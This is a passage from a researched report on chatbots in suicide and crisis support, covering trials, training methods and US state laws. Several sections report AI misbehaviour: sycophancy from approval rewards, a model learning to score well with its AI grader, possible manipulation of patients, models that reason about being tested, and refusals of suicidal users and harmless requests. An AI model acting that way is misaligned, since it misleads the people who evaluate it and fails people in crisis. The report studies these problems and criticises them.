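The average effect is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.004 to 0.59, so the true average could be almost zero or more than moderate. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, since the effect of a new chatbot could be anything from substantial harm to a huge benefit.

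Part of this spread comes from combining very different trials. The 14 include one of a chatbot for practising spoken English, one in which ChatGPT answered questions from patients about to have knee surgery, and the Hong Kong comparison. Worrying less about a knee operation is a benefit, but it is weak evidence about depression. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the estimate leaves out Kai and the separate ChatGPT trial.

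The benefits may also fade. An earlier meta-analysis, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, covered avatars and virtual-reality characters as well as chatbots. It found short-term effect sizes of 0.29 for both depression and anxiety. At longer follow-up, the effect size was 0.16 for depression and 0.08 for anxiety, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero for anxiety.

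### Who was missing from the trials

The table shows whom each of the five main trials excluded on mental-health grounds, and what the researchers reported about safety.

| Trial | Whom the researchers left out | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis | Staff stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct a reply |
| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | People with acute suicidality, psychosis or another severe condition, or already in therapy or on psychiatric medication | Clinicians reviewed flagged messages and could contact the student |
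| ChatMind and ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | People in treatment for any psychiatric condition | No adverse events reported |
| Woebot (Campellone and colleagues) | People with suicidal thoughts and a plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year | No serious adverse events |
| Hong Kong chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | Nobody on grounds of suicide risk | Staff phoned participants who seemed to be at risk |

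The Therabot trial's exclusion criterion comes from its registration, as reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. Read literally, it would admit someone who had suicidal thoughts but was not being treated for them. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff interventions included responses to suicidal ideation, so some such people evidently took part.

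*Anna vs. Judith*, which compares two AI therapies for social anxiety, similarly excludes people with clear suicidal intent or plans, those who attempted suicide in the previous three months, and those whose main problem is severe depression. Researchers have good reason to exclude them, since participants use these apps alone at home, often at night, when nobody on the team could reach them quickly. But ChatGPT has no such criteria, and its users include people like those these trials turned away.

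None of the five trials used suicide attempts as an outcome. Any attempt would have been recorded only as an adverse event, if at all, and small trials often miss rare events. If nobody in a group has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group. For the 81 people who used the generative Woebot, that is 3.7 per cent, or one in 27, and they were chosen for being at lower risk.

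Older trials often report even less about safety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, and its summary lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of them, all except the Therabot study.

### Relief over weeks and help within the hour

The trials support the fairly limited claim that some chatbots modestly reduce mild or moderate symptoms in adults who want to use them, at least for a few weeks. The Kai trial paper similarly calls such chatbots "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool."

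Crisis intervention is a different job from reducing symptoms. Someone's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire covering the past two weeks, can improve even if they were in danger on one of those nights. A chatbot can teach useful ways to challenge gloomy thoughts without having to find out whether a user has a suicide plan. Averages also hide rare failures, so a trial would probably report success if a chatbot helped 99 people a little and made one person's suicidal crisis worse.

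In most of these trials, the designers also had the chatbot direct users in danger to outside help. Woebot's software checked every message before it reached the language model. If someone expressed a clear intention to harm themselves, the software withheld the message from the model and the app offered a list of helplines. Therabot prompted users to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and Kai gave out hotline numbers and alerted clinicians. So when these products worked safely, they had referral, human backup or both. The trials didn't compare this arrangement with bridging support, so they can't show that it is better, and they don't show that a chatbot can manage a crisis by itself.

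Kai users who sent more messages improved more, perhaps because talking to Kai helped, or perhaps because people who felt better kept using it. Either way, a company guided by this result would train its chatbot to keep people talking to it, even though someone in a crisis may need to be referred to other help.

Treating depression early may prevent some crises, which is a good reason to develop therapy chatbots. But no trial here tested whether it does, and the answer would not help decide what a chatbot should say to someone who is already in danger.

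### Koko's test of overcoming reluctance

The most relevant trial is older than ChatGPT and took place on Koko, an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reported on 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. A classifier flagged the posts, and trained moderators decided the uncertain cases. About two-thirds of the users agreed that they were in a crisis, and over half of those said the main problem was suicidal thoughts.

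Everyone saw a list of crisis services, and the 805 people in the control group saw nothing more. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services, and 21.8 per cent said "very likely". The rest got a menu of common reservations. Choosing one brought up a reply of two or three sentences that acknowledged the concern and then corrected it. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police were told that this happens in fewer than one per cent of cases.

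Koko contacted everyone again some hours later to ask whether they had tried any of the services. Those who had received the extra messages reported 23 per cent more use than the control group. This is direct evidence for asking people what is stopping them and responding to the answer, as proponents want chatbots to do. Nepal and colleagues found that today's chatbots rarely ask people what is stopping them.

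The result has weaknesses. Only 41.3 per cent of users answered the follow-up, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. The two groups responded at almost the same rate, which is reassuring, but nobody knows what the non-respondents did. The researchers also relied on self-reports, and people whom an app has just urged to call may be more likely to say they did. Morris co-founded Koko, which sold safety services to social networks.

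One finding suggests that chatbots should be careful about accepting a user's denial of a crisis. Some users told Koko it had wrongly identified them as being in crisis. Of those who answered the follow-up, 40.7 per cent said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that these users had been hiding how bad things were. They may instead have answered the follow-up carelessly, which would also make the trial's main result less reliable.

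Koko ran the experiment with the same tool it used to test colour schemes, assigning people to a group when they joined. Users had agreed to take part in research by accepting the app's terms and conditions, which many people never read.

### A Dutch trial with a less hopeful result

A suicide-prevention helpline in the Netherlands, 113, tried a similar idea on its website. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people whose answers to an online self-test indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who had little interest in contacting the helpline. Each participant chose a reason for their reluctance from a list. Half then received a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The other half received general advice.

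At the end, each person could press a button to contact the helpline or a button to leave. Among those who finished, 33.1 per cent of the first group and 35.7 per cent of the second chose the helpline. The tailored message made no detectable difference to this choice, although those who received it said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later.

Both results could be correct. Koko asked people about the hours that followed, while the Dutch researchers measured an immediate choice, so the messages may work only after a delay. But a recorded click is better evidence than a person's own report, and the Dutch trial should lower expectations that a few well-chosen sentences will persuade someone to call.

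Fewer than 10 per cent of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, 266 of the 1,222 participants (22 per cent) chose the helpline, even counting everyone who left early as a refusal. Asking people about their reluctance and then showing them a button may have helped, whichever message they saw. But because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to the ordinary test, the difference may also reflect volunteers who were more open to help than other test-takers.

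A small piece of evidence suggests that automated prompts don't make people hide their suicidal thoughts. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a tool that sends messages promoting crisis services to people at risk. Participants did not report less suicidal intent as the study went on, as they probably would have if they had been trying to avoid the messages. They were only moderately satisfied with the tool, perhaps because many were sceptical of crisis lines. The study tested whether people could use the tool, not whether it got them to call.

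All three tools used fixed messages, which deal badly with one of the most common reasons for not calling. In the Dutch trial, 27 per cent of those who finished said their problems weren't serious enough, although all of them had severe suicidal thoughts. Koko's designers left a similar reason off their menu because they couldn't know whether a given user was in danger, and feared that contradicting users would put them off. A language model could ask such a person what has been happening and respond to what they say. No trial described here tested whether that would lead more people to call.

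## Can crisis skills be trained into a model without new harms?

A chatbot would have to learn how to find out why someone won't call for help and respond to that reason. Telling it to be warm may not be enough, since such instructions often lowered models' scores for handling risk on K-Bench. Developers can instead train a model further, which changes the numbers inside it that determine its replies. They have tried this using counsellors' transcripts, simulated patients, and replies that clinicians write and grade.

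### Imitating good counsellors

*CARE*, the tool that suggests replies to human counsellors, learned by imitation. Its developers had 30,232 Hebrew and 2,376 Arabic chats from Sahar, a suicide-prevention chatline staffed by trained volunteers. After each chat, the volunteer rates how well they were able to help, from 1 to 5. For each language, the developers picked 1,000 chats rated 4 or 5, using 800 for training and 200 for testing.

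The researchers started with Gemma, a Google model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained a separate version for each language. At each point in a chat, the model is given everything written so far and predicts the counsellor's next message. The training software then adjusts the model to make the counsellor's real message more likely. It makes no such adjustment for messages from the person in distress, so the model learns only the counsellor's side. The 800 Hebrew chats provided 12,100 training examples.

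The tests measured how closely the suggestions resembled what the counsellors had really written.

| Measure | Hebrew, before and after training | Arabic, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.07 → 0.33 |
| Shared pairs of words (ROUGE-2, from 0 to 1) | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.002 → 0.24 |
| Precision of wording (BLEU, from 0 to 100) | 1.1 → 6.1 | 0.7 → 20.4 |
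| Distance from counsellors' style (perplexity, lower is closer) | 3.5 → 3.3 | 7.2 → 2.6 |

CARE's suggestions were also closer in meaning to the counsellor's. They used the same technique as the counsellor, such as reflecting a feeling back or prompting the person to say more, 53 per cent of the time in Hebrew and 74 per cent in Arabic, significantly more often than those of three models without this training.

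A reply can be excellent without resembling the counsellor's, and no expert checked whether CARE's suggestions were safe. The volunteers rated their own chats, so the model may have learned mostly from easy ones. Only about 17 per cent of all the Hebrew chats and 10 per cent of the Arabic ones showed signs of suicide risk. These weaknesses are tolerable in CARE because a counsellor decides what to send, but nobody would catch a bad reply from a chatbot talking to people directly.

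A model trained by imitation may also learn the wrong role. In one example, ordinary Gemma told a distressed person to contact a professional, while CARE's sample replies reflected the person's feelings. Reflecting feelings makes sense on Sahar, where the person has already reached a human helper. A general-purpose chatbot trained on the same chats could learn to respond as though the person already had human help.

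### Practising on simulated patients

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used it to teach a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct a psychiatrist's first interview. The training worked as follows:

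1. A language model wrote 48,243 fictional psychiatric patients, each with a history, a personality and facts they would not reveal at once.
2. A second model played the patient. It updated the patient's mood and openness after every message, so a patient who felt interrogated might deny a problem that they would have admitted to a gentler interviewer.
3. The model in training interviewed the same patient several times.
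4. The model that had written the patients also graded each interview. It gave points for things like assessing risk and building rapport, and took points away for missing warning signs or judging a case less urgent than it was.
5. The software made the model more likely to do what it had done in the better-scoring interviews.

The researchers then tested the model on 256 new simulated patients designed to provoke mistakes, for example by hiding a crisis behind a physical complaint. The model under-triaged 30.5 per cent of them (78 patients) before training and 12.9 per cent (33 patients) afterwards. Missed warning signs fell from 10.9 to 6.2 per cent.

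This is a big improvement, but the model that judged it was from the same family as the training grader. The main results also don't include a rate for the opposite mistake, sending people to emergency care unnecessarily, so part of the gain could have come from treating more cases as urgent.

In a second test, 32 psychiatrists played 60 patients, each talking to the trained and untrained versions at least 48 hours apart without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and scored the trained version higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. It averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skill, where 3 means satisfactory, compared with 2.32 for the untrained version. The psychiatrists playing patients found that the trained version followed 82 per cent of the good communication practices on a list, and the untrained version 65 per cent.

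The skills the model learned from simulated patients therefore carried over to conversations with people, at least when those people were acting. But the psychiatrists did not measure under-triage, so the evidence on under-triage, which matters most in a crisis, still comes only from simulation. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns to finish an interview, compared with 8 for the untrained one. A psychiatrist may want an interview that thorough, but someone in acute danger could stop responding long before it ends.

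Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready to work without a clinician. They point out that a filter that blocks dangerous sentences doesn't help when the model fails to ask about danger.

### Learning from clinicians' examples and grades

The companies behind the best-known chatbots rely heavily on expert judgement. Under the method OpenAI described in October 2025, the company first defines the kinds of harm and writes guides to good and bad replies, then measures how often problems occur and has outside experts review the definitions. It then trains the model, changes the product and measures again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, or giving general advice.

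Clinicians who reviewed answers to 630 difficult cases involving suicide or self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, while two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. So for many replies, OpenAI has to train the model towards one side of a disagreement among clinicians.

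OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses automated graders to compare the versions before and after the update. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent in tests of self-harm intent, from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent in tests of requests for self-harm instructions, and from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent in tests of unhealthy emotional reliance.

These gains probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would also score higher. The tests are also deliberately extreme. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that they are typically very long conversations into which it has inserted bad replies from earlier models. The scores therefore don't show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

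OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk situations and refuses fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging because improving one often worsens the other.

Anthropic uses advice from suicide-prevention specialists in training Claude, and tests the model without the app's standing instructions to see how it behaves by itself. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It dealt with the problem largely by changing the Claude app's instructions, which helps people who use the app but not necessarily those who use other companies' products built on the same model.

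Anthropic again found mixed results with the next version, Mythos 5.1, and again found that the app's instructions helped. A company therefore can't train a crisis skill once and assume later models will keep it.

### When reassurance is the wrong reply

Some critics think ordinary safety training already does harm. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and learns that they can bear the distress. The therapist normally keeps the patient focused on the memory until the exercise is over.

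The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, but then often interrupted the exercise by telling the patient to breathe slowly or notice the room around them. Three of the four wrote "you are safe" in 34 to 42 per cent of their replies. Three AI judges objected 274 times to mentions of crisis lines or emergency services, but only two of those objections were to replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sometimes treated the memory as a current emergency, advising a patient recalling a hostage-taking to follow the authorities' instructions.

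In scenarios with imminent risk, three of the models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. There were just six of these scenarios, and the paper's figures for them conflict, with Sonnet scoring 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

The researchers also gave the models 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought. They repeated 29 exercises with an added remark, such as one about having thoughts of self-harm. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, often failed to finish the exercise, and its completion score fell from 92 to 71 per cent. Sonnet usually did the exercise but added a question about safety, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

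Suhas and colleagues count Sonnet's safety check as a failure and describe the two models that added no safety content as robust. By the standards of crisis work, these judgments should be reversed, because a counsellor who hears that someone has been thinking of hurting themselves should ask about it, even during an exercise about housework.

The study also does not show that safety training caused the problems. It included no model without such training, and some of the models may have lacked knowledge of how exposure therapy works. No human clinicians checked the AI judges' scores.

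It does show that the same reply can be good in a crisis and bad in therapy. Drawing a person's attention to the room around them may help if they are panicking alone at night, but it can undermine treatment if they are a patient deliberately facing a memory. A model trained for crises could therefore be bad at exposure therapy, which is a good reason not to offer it for that purpose.

### Why a model turns away a suicidal person

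Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied what happens inside a model when it refuses to engage with someone who is suicidal. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide, and calculated the average difference between the two groups. They used this difference as a refusal signal, a pattern in the activations that is stronger when the model is about to refuse.

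They then gave the models real social-media posts by people disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two small models that refused most often, the same signal helped predict which posts the model would refuse. These models seem to reject some pleas for help partly through the process they use to reject dangerous requests.

Removing this signal got Llama to reply but did not give it the skill to reply well. The researchers tested this on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the models had refused. Llama's refusals fell from 34.0 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of replies with at least one fault, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information, rose from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent.

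A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, check immediate safety and direct the person to support, with different advice for three levels of concern. Across eight models and three sets of posts, it significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Merely labelling the Reddit posts with signs of suicide risk made four of the eight models worse.

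The protocol reduced faulty replies as well as refusals. When the researchers restored the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini with the protocol still in place, refusals rose from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent. But only 3.7 per cent of replies had a fault, compared with 44.7 per cent without the protocol.

Goel and colleagues used a small AI model as the judge and tested replies to single posts, not whole conversations. They also adapted the list of faults, so the protocol may have partly revealed the judging criteria to the models. The protocol was a set of instructions, and nobody yet knows whether training would produce the same effect. Still, the result suggests that models need specific guidance on what to do, not just a general request for warmth.

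### Pleasing the user or the grader

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns the reward, so a model rewarded for users' approval is likely to become sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was still working on sycophancy. A user in crisis may well prefer a reply that accepts their decision not to tell anyone, and training on approval could reinforce that reply.

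Companies can use other judges, but these have biases too. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on nearly 7,000 pairs of replies from therapy conversations. One reply in each pair came from the original counselling case, and a language model wrote the other to be subtly harmful, for instance by not really listening. Three licensed therapists chose the original reply in 86 to 94 per cent of a sample of 200 pairs. The reward models were much less dependable, with substantial weaknesses in consistency.

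Language models tend to prefer their own incomplete replies to replies that include what clinicians asked for, so training a model on its own grades could reinforce its omissions.

Even a careful rubric can teach a model to score well at the expense of the person. In the psychiatric-intake study, the AI grader preferred the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs of transcripts, while psychiatrists grading the same transcripts preferred it in 46. The effect size was about twice as large under the AI grader as under the psychiatrists, and about three times as large when an AI also played the patient. The model had clearly learned something useful, but it had probably also learned to score well with its grader in ways that didn't make it better.

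Rewarding a desirable outcome could also cause trouble. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up might learn to manipulate them into it. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded whenever a user agreed to call a crisis line might learn to frighten people into agreeing, or to accept insincere agreement.

A capable model may also work out that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how graders will score them, and warns that a model that shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. The warning concerns OpenAI's general alignment tests, but a chatbot that behaved well only when a crisis looked like a test would be especially dangerous.

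### Treating ordinary sadness as a crisis

Most people who tell a chatbot that they are sad are not in danger, but a model trained on crises may respond as though they were. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this can happen. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, on about 7,000 risky messages about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. The target replies came from only 14 handwritten examples. For comparison, they gave detailed written instructions to the same model without this training.

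| Result | Untrained model | With detailed instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that referred the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance of the reply (out of 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding requests refused | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Similar but unsafe requests refused | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

The trained model nearly always referred people to help, but its replies often didn't fit the situation. It treated some factual or harmless questions as crises, suggested the wrong services, and sometimes mistook victims of violence for people planning it. On a separate test, it rarely refused harmless requests but also failed to refuse most unsafe ones. The detailed instructions produced more relevant replies but doubled refusals of harmless requests.

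The result isn't surprising, since there were only 14 model answers to learn from. A large company could use far more varied examples. These should include grief, break-ups, dark jokes and crime novels, where the right response is an ordinary one. Someone who gets a suicide questionnaire when their dog has just died may not mention their feelings to the chatbot again.

Memory can also cause a model to overreact. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use safety summaries, which are notes on earlier warning signs. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave these notes an average score of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Even with that average, a few notes could be badly mistaken, and one of them might lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal.

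### Crisis conversations as training data

The most realistic training material comes from people when they are most vulnerable. *CARE* used software to remove names and other identifying details from Sahar's chats, then applied more filters to catch phone numbers and anything else the software had missed. The developers also kept the data on local computers and did not send it to commercial models such as GPT-4o or Claude.

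Removing names doesn't always make someone anonymous. A chat might describe an unusual job, a recent accident and a small town, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise the person. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text, so a detail the filters missed could in principle appear in a reply to a stranger. CARE's developers do not report how often identifying details got past the filters.

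Consent is an even harder problem, because someone contacting a crisis line is in no state to weigh up a data policy and may not expect a company to learn from the conversation. In 2022, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing anonymised data with Loris, a for-profit company it had created, after the arrangement became public and drew strong criticism. Some people may avoid crisis chats if they think their conversations will become training data.

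Simulated patients avoid this problem, but they may not behave like real people in danger. A reasonable compromise would be to train mostly on invented conversations written or corrected by counsellors, and to use real ones only from people who agree after the crisis has passed.

### Training a bridge without training a therapist

Bridging support and therapy both involve acknowledging pain and asking open questions, often in the same words. They differ mainly in their purpose and in when the conversation ends. Grading replies one at a time can't teach a model that difference, because a question like "What has this week been like?" could begin either kind of conversation.

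OpenAI's published sample replies show how easily a bridge to human help can blend into therapy. In one, a user is terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT offers grounding steps and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person, as a bridge should. But it also explains how stress can make ordinary things seem hostile, then asks what feels most frightening, as a therapist might.

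A developer could train for the difference by grading whole conversations. The model would score higher for finding out what stops the user from telling someone and for helping them take one step towards contacting a particular person. It would lose points for diagnosing the user, exploring their childhood or continuing to ask questions once they were ready to make the call. The protocol Goel and colleagues tested comes closest to this, since it requires support and a check on immediate safety but rules out clinical assessment and treatment. OpenAI's results on emotional reliance suggest that training can also teach a model to direct users back to other people.

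Bridging support can therefore probably be trained without teaching a model to diagnose or treat people. The training is much less likely to keep out everything that feels like therapy, and perhaps it shouldn't, because a distressed person needs some of the patience a therapist offers. None of these studies measured whether crisis training made a model more likely to act as a therapist afterwards. That may be hardest to prevent when a user who felt better after talking to the chatbot returns the next evening, no longer in danger, and wants to keep talking.

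## Does crisis support without a licence breach law or professional norms?

A chatbot trained to ask about suicide and help write a safety plan would do some of the work that psychologists need a licence for, though volunteers on crisis lines do the same work without one. Most of the new law on whether a chatbot is more like a psychologist or a volunteer comes from American states, and they disagree.

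### What a licence does

Before a state licenses a psychologist, the applicant normally has to earn a doctorate, practise under supervision and pass an exam. The licence sets a scope of practice, the acts that the law reserves for people with that training. Licensed psychologists must also keep what patients tell them confidential and take reasonable care when a patient is in danger. If they fail, they can lose their licence or have to pay damages.

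In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the best-known case on the duty to protect, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty is slightly different when the patient is suicidal. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents, but accepted that failing to take suitable precautions could be malpractice. So clinicians must act to protect a suicidal patient, but they have some choice about how.

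People without a licence may owe much less. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a mental-health professional. It reasoned in part that such a duty could discourage people from offering or seeking this kind of help.

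### Why volunteers may do crisis work

Crisis lines make up for their volunteers' lack of a licence with training, live supervision and a protocol for deciding when to send emergency services. Centres in the 988 network need accreditation from an outside body. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers from most claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not shield the charity they work for, which can still be sued for their mistakes.

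An AI company could provide most of this. It can train the chatbot and publish a protocol, and it is easier to find and sue than a small charity. But it lacks live supervision. The reviewers behind OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature read conversations that the software has flagged, but they can't take over from ChatGPT the way a supervisor can from a volunteer.

Professional codes of ethics bind only members of the profession, so a software company can't breach one, but a psychologist who helps design its chatbot must still follow theirs. The mental-health professions have spent decades teaching teachers, coaches and relatives to ask about suicide, but they object when outsiders diagnose people, treat them or pose as licensed. Bridging support involves none of these. It is less clear whether full crisis intervention is acceptable, because volunteers who assess risk and write safety plans have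 a supervisor nearby.

### Bans on offering therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

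The Act also defines "therapeutic communication" very broadly, including offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress. This matters mainly for licensed professionals, who may not let AI communicate with clients in this way or detect clients' emotions or mental states. The rule for companies doesn't use the term, though a court might look at the definition when deciding what counts as therapy.

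Oddly, a service with clinicians could face tighter limits than ChatGPT. Sona, the chatbot with clinicians on call, used software to find signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations. Licensed professionals in Illinois who used the same software with their own clients might break the rule against letting AI detect mental states, even though the software is meant to get a clinician on the phone.

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems that are "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental-health care if a person provided it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that picked up some counselling skills from its general training. A company that prepared its chatbot more carefully, by deliberately training it on counsellors' conversations and having clinicians grade the replies, could face greater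 legal risk.

That company would have a reasonable defence. Nevada's definition covers the care that licensed providers typically give for mental illnesses and disorders, and unlicensed volunteers routinely give crisis support. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide for social workers, lists chatbots posing as therapists and apps offering diagnoses or treatment plans among the things the law prohibits, and a chatbot that helps someone phone their sister is very different from either.

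Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Trials of mental-health chatbots provide some evidence for this objection when users have mild or moderate symptoms, but very little when they are in a suicidal crisis.

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, covers any chatbot that holds therapist-like conversations and that a reasonable person would believe can help users manage or treat mental-health conditions. ChatGPT could meet this definition regardless of OpenAI's terms of service. Covered companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and may not sell what users tell it. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

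Utah exempts software that only analyses what someone writes in order to connect them with a human therapist. This exemption is too narrow to cover ChatGPT, which does many other things. Even a tool built only to connect people to 988 might not qualify, because many crisis counsellors aren't licensed therapists.

Five more states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine and Vermont ban AI from providing therapy or mental-health services on its own. From January 2027, Rhode Island will allow only licensed professionals to provide therapy, much as Illinois does. Tennessee bans only AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental-health professionals.

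The fifth law, Colorado's, is narrower than the ban on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's describes. The original bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) would have let only regulated professionals offer psychotherapy. The final version, *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), limits how professionals use AI and bans misleading claims by everyone else. It explicitly exempts tools for "safety planning" if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Of these laws, it most clearly permits software to help with a safety plan.

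### Duties to respond to a crisis

Other laws require chatbots to act when a user is in danger. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, forbids a company to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The California Supreme Court refused to impose this duty on the pastors in *Nally*.

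Under SB 243, companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report every year how many referral notices they issued. They don't have to report how many users reached anyone, so a company could look diligent just by showing the same banner many times. They must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal points out that the law offers no guidance on what those are. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

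The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets a similar rule for AI companions. A companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers the user to a service such as 988. "Address" could include asking what is wrong and staying in the conversation, but the referral is the only response the law specifies.

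By mid-2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, all of which require a crisis protocol, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState adds that most of these laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, which may leave out some general-purpose chatbots. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets users sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Gluck and Fryc, who track this legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, find that definitions of "chatbot" differ so widely that similar systems may face different rules in different states.

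California added stronger rules for children in September 2026 through Adam's Law (SB 1119). The law is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its crisis rules start in July 2027 and apply when a company determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm.

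Companies must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Lecher instead reports that they will have to alert parents. If companies know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, they must notify a parent where practicable.

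Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. So the company has to judge how imminent the danger is while keeping its chatbot from attempting treatment. It could leave that judgement to human reviewers, but software would almost certainly choose which conversations they read.

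The limits on use could also cause trouble in a crisis. By default, a child's session with a chatbot may last no more than an hour, and the clause that sets this limit makes no exception for emergencies. A careful company would make sure the timer didn't end the conversation when a child was about to call for help. Memory of past conversations will be off by default, although companies may keep information they need for the child's safety.

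### Bans on implying a licence

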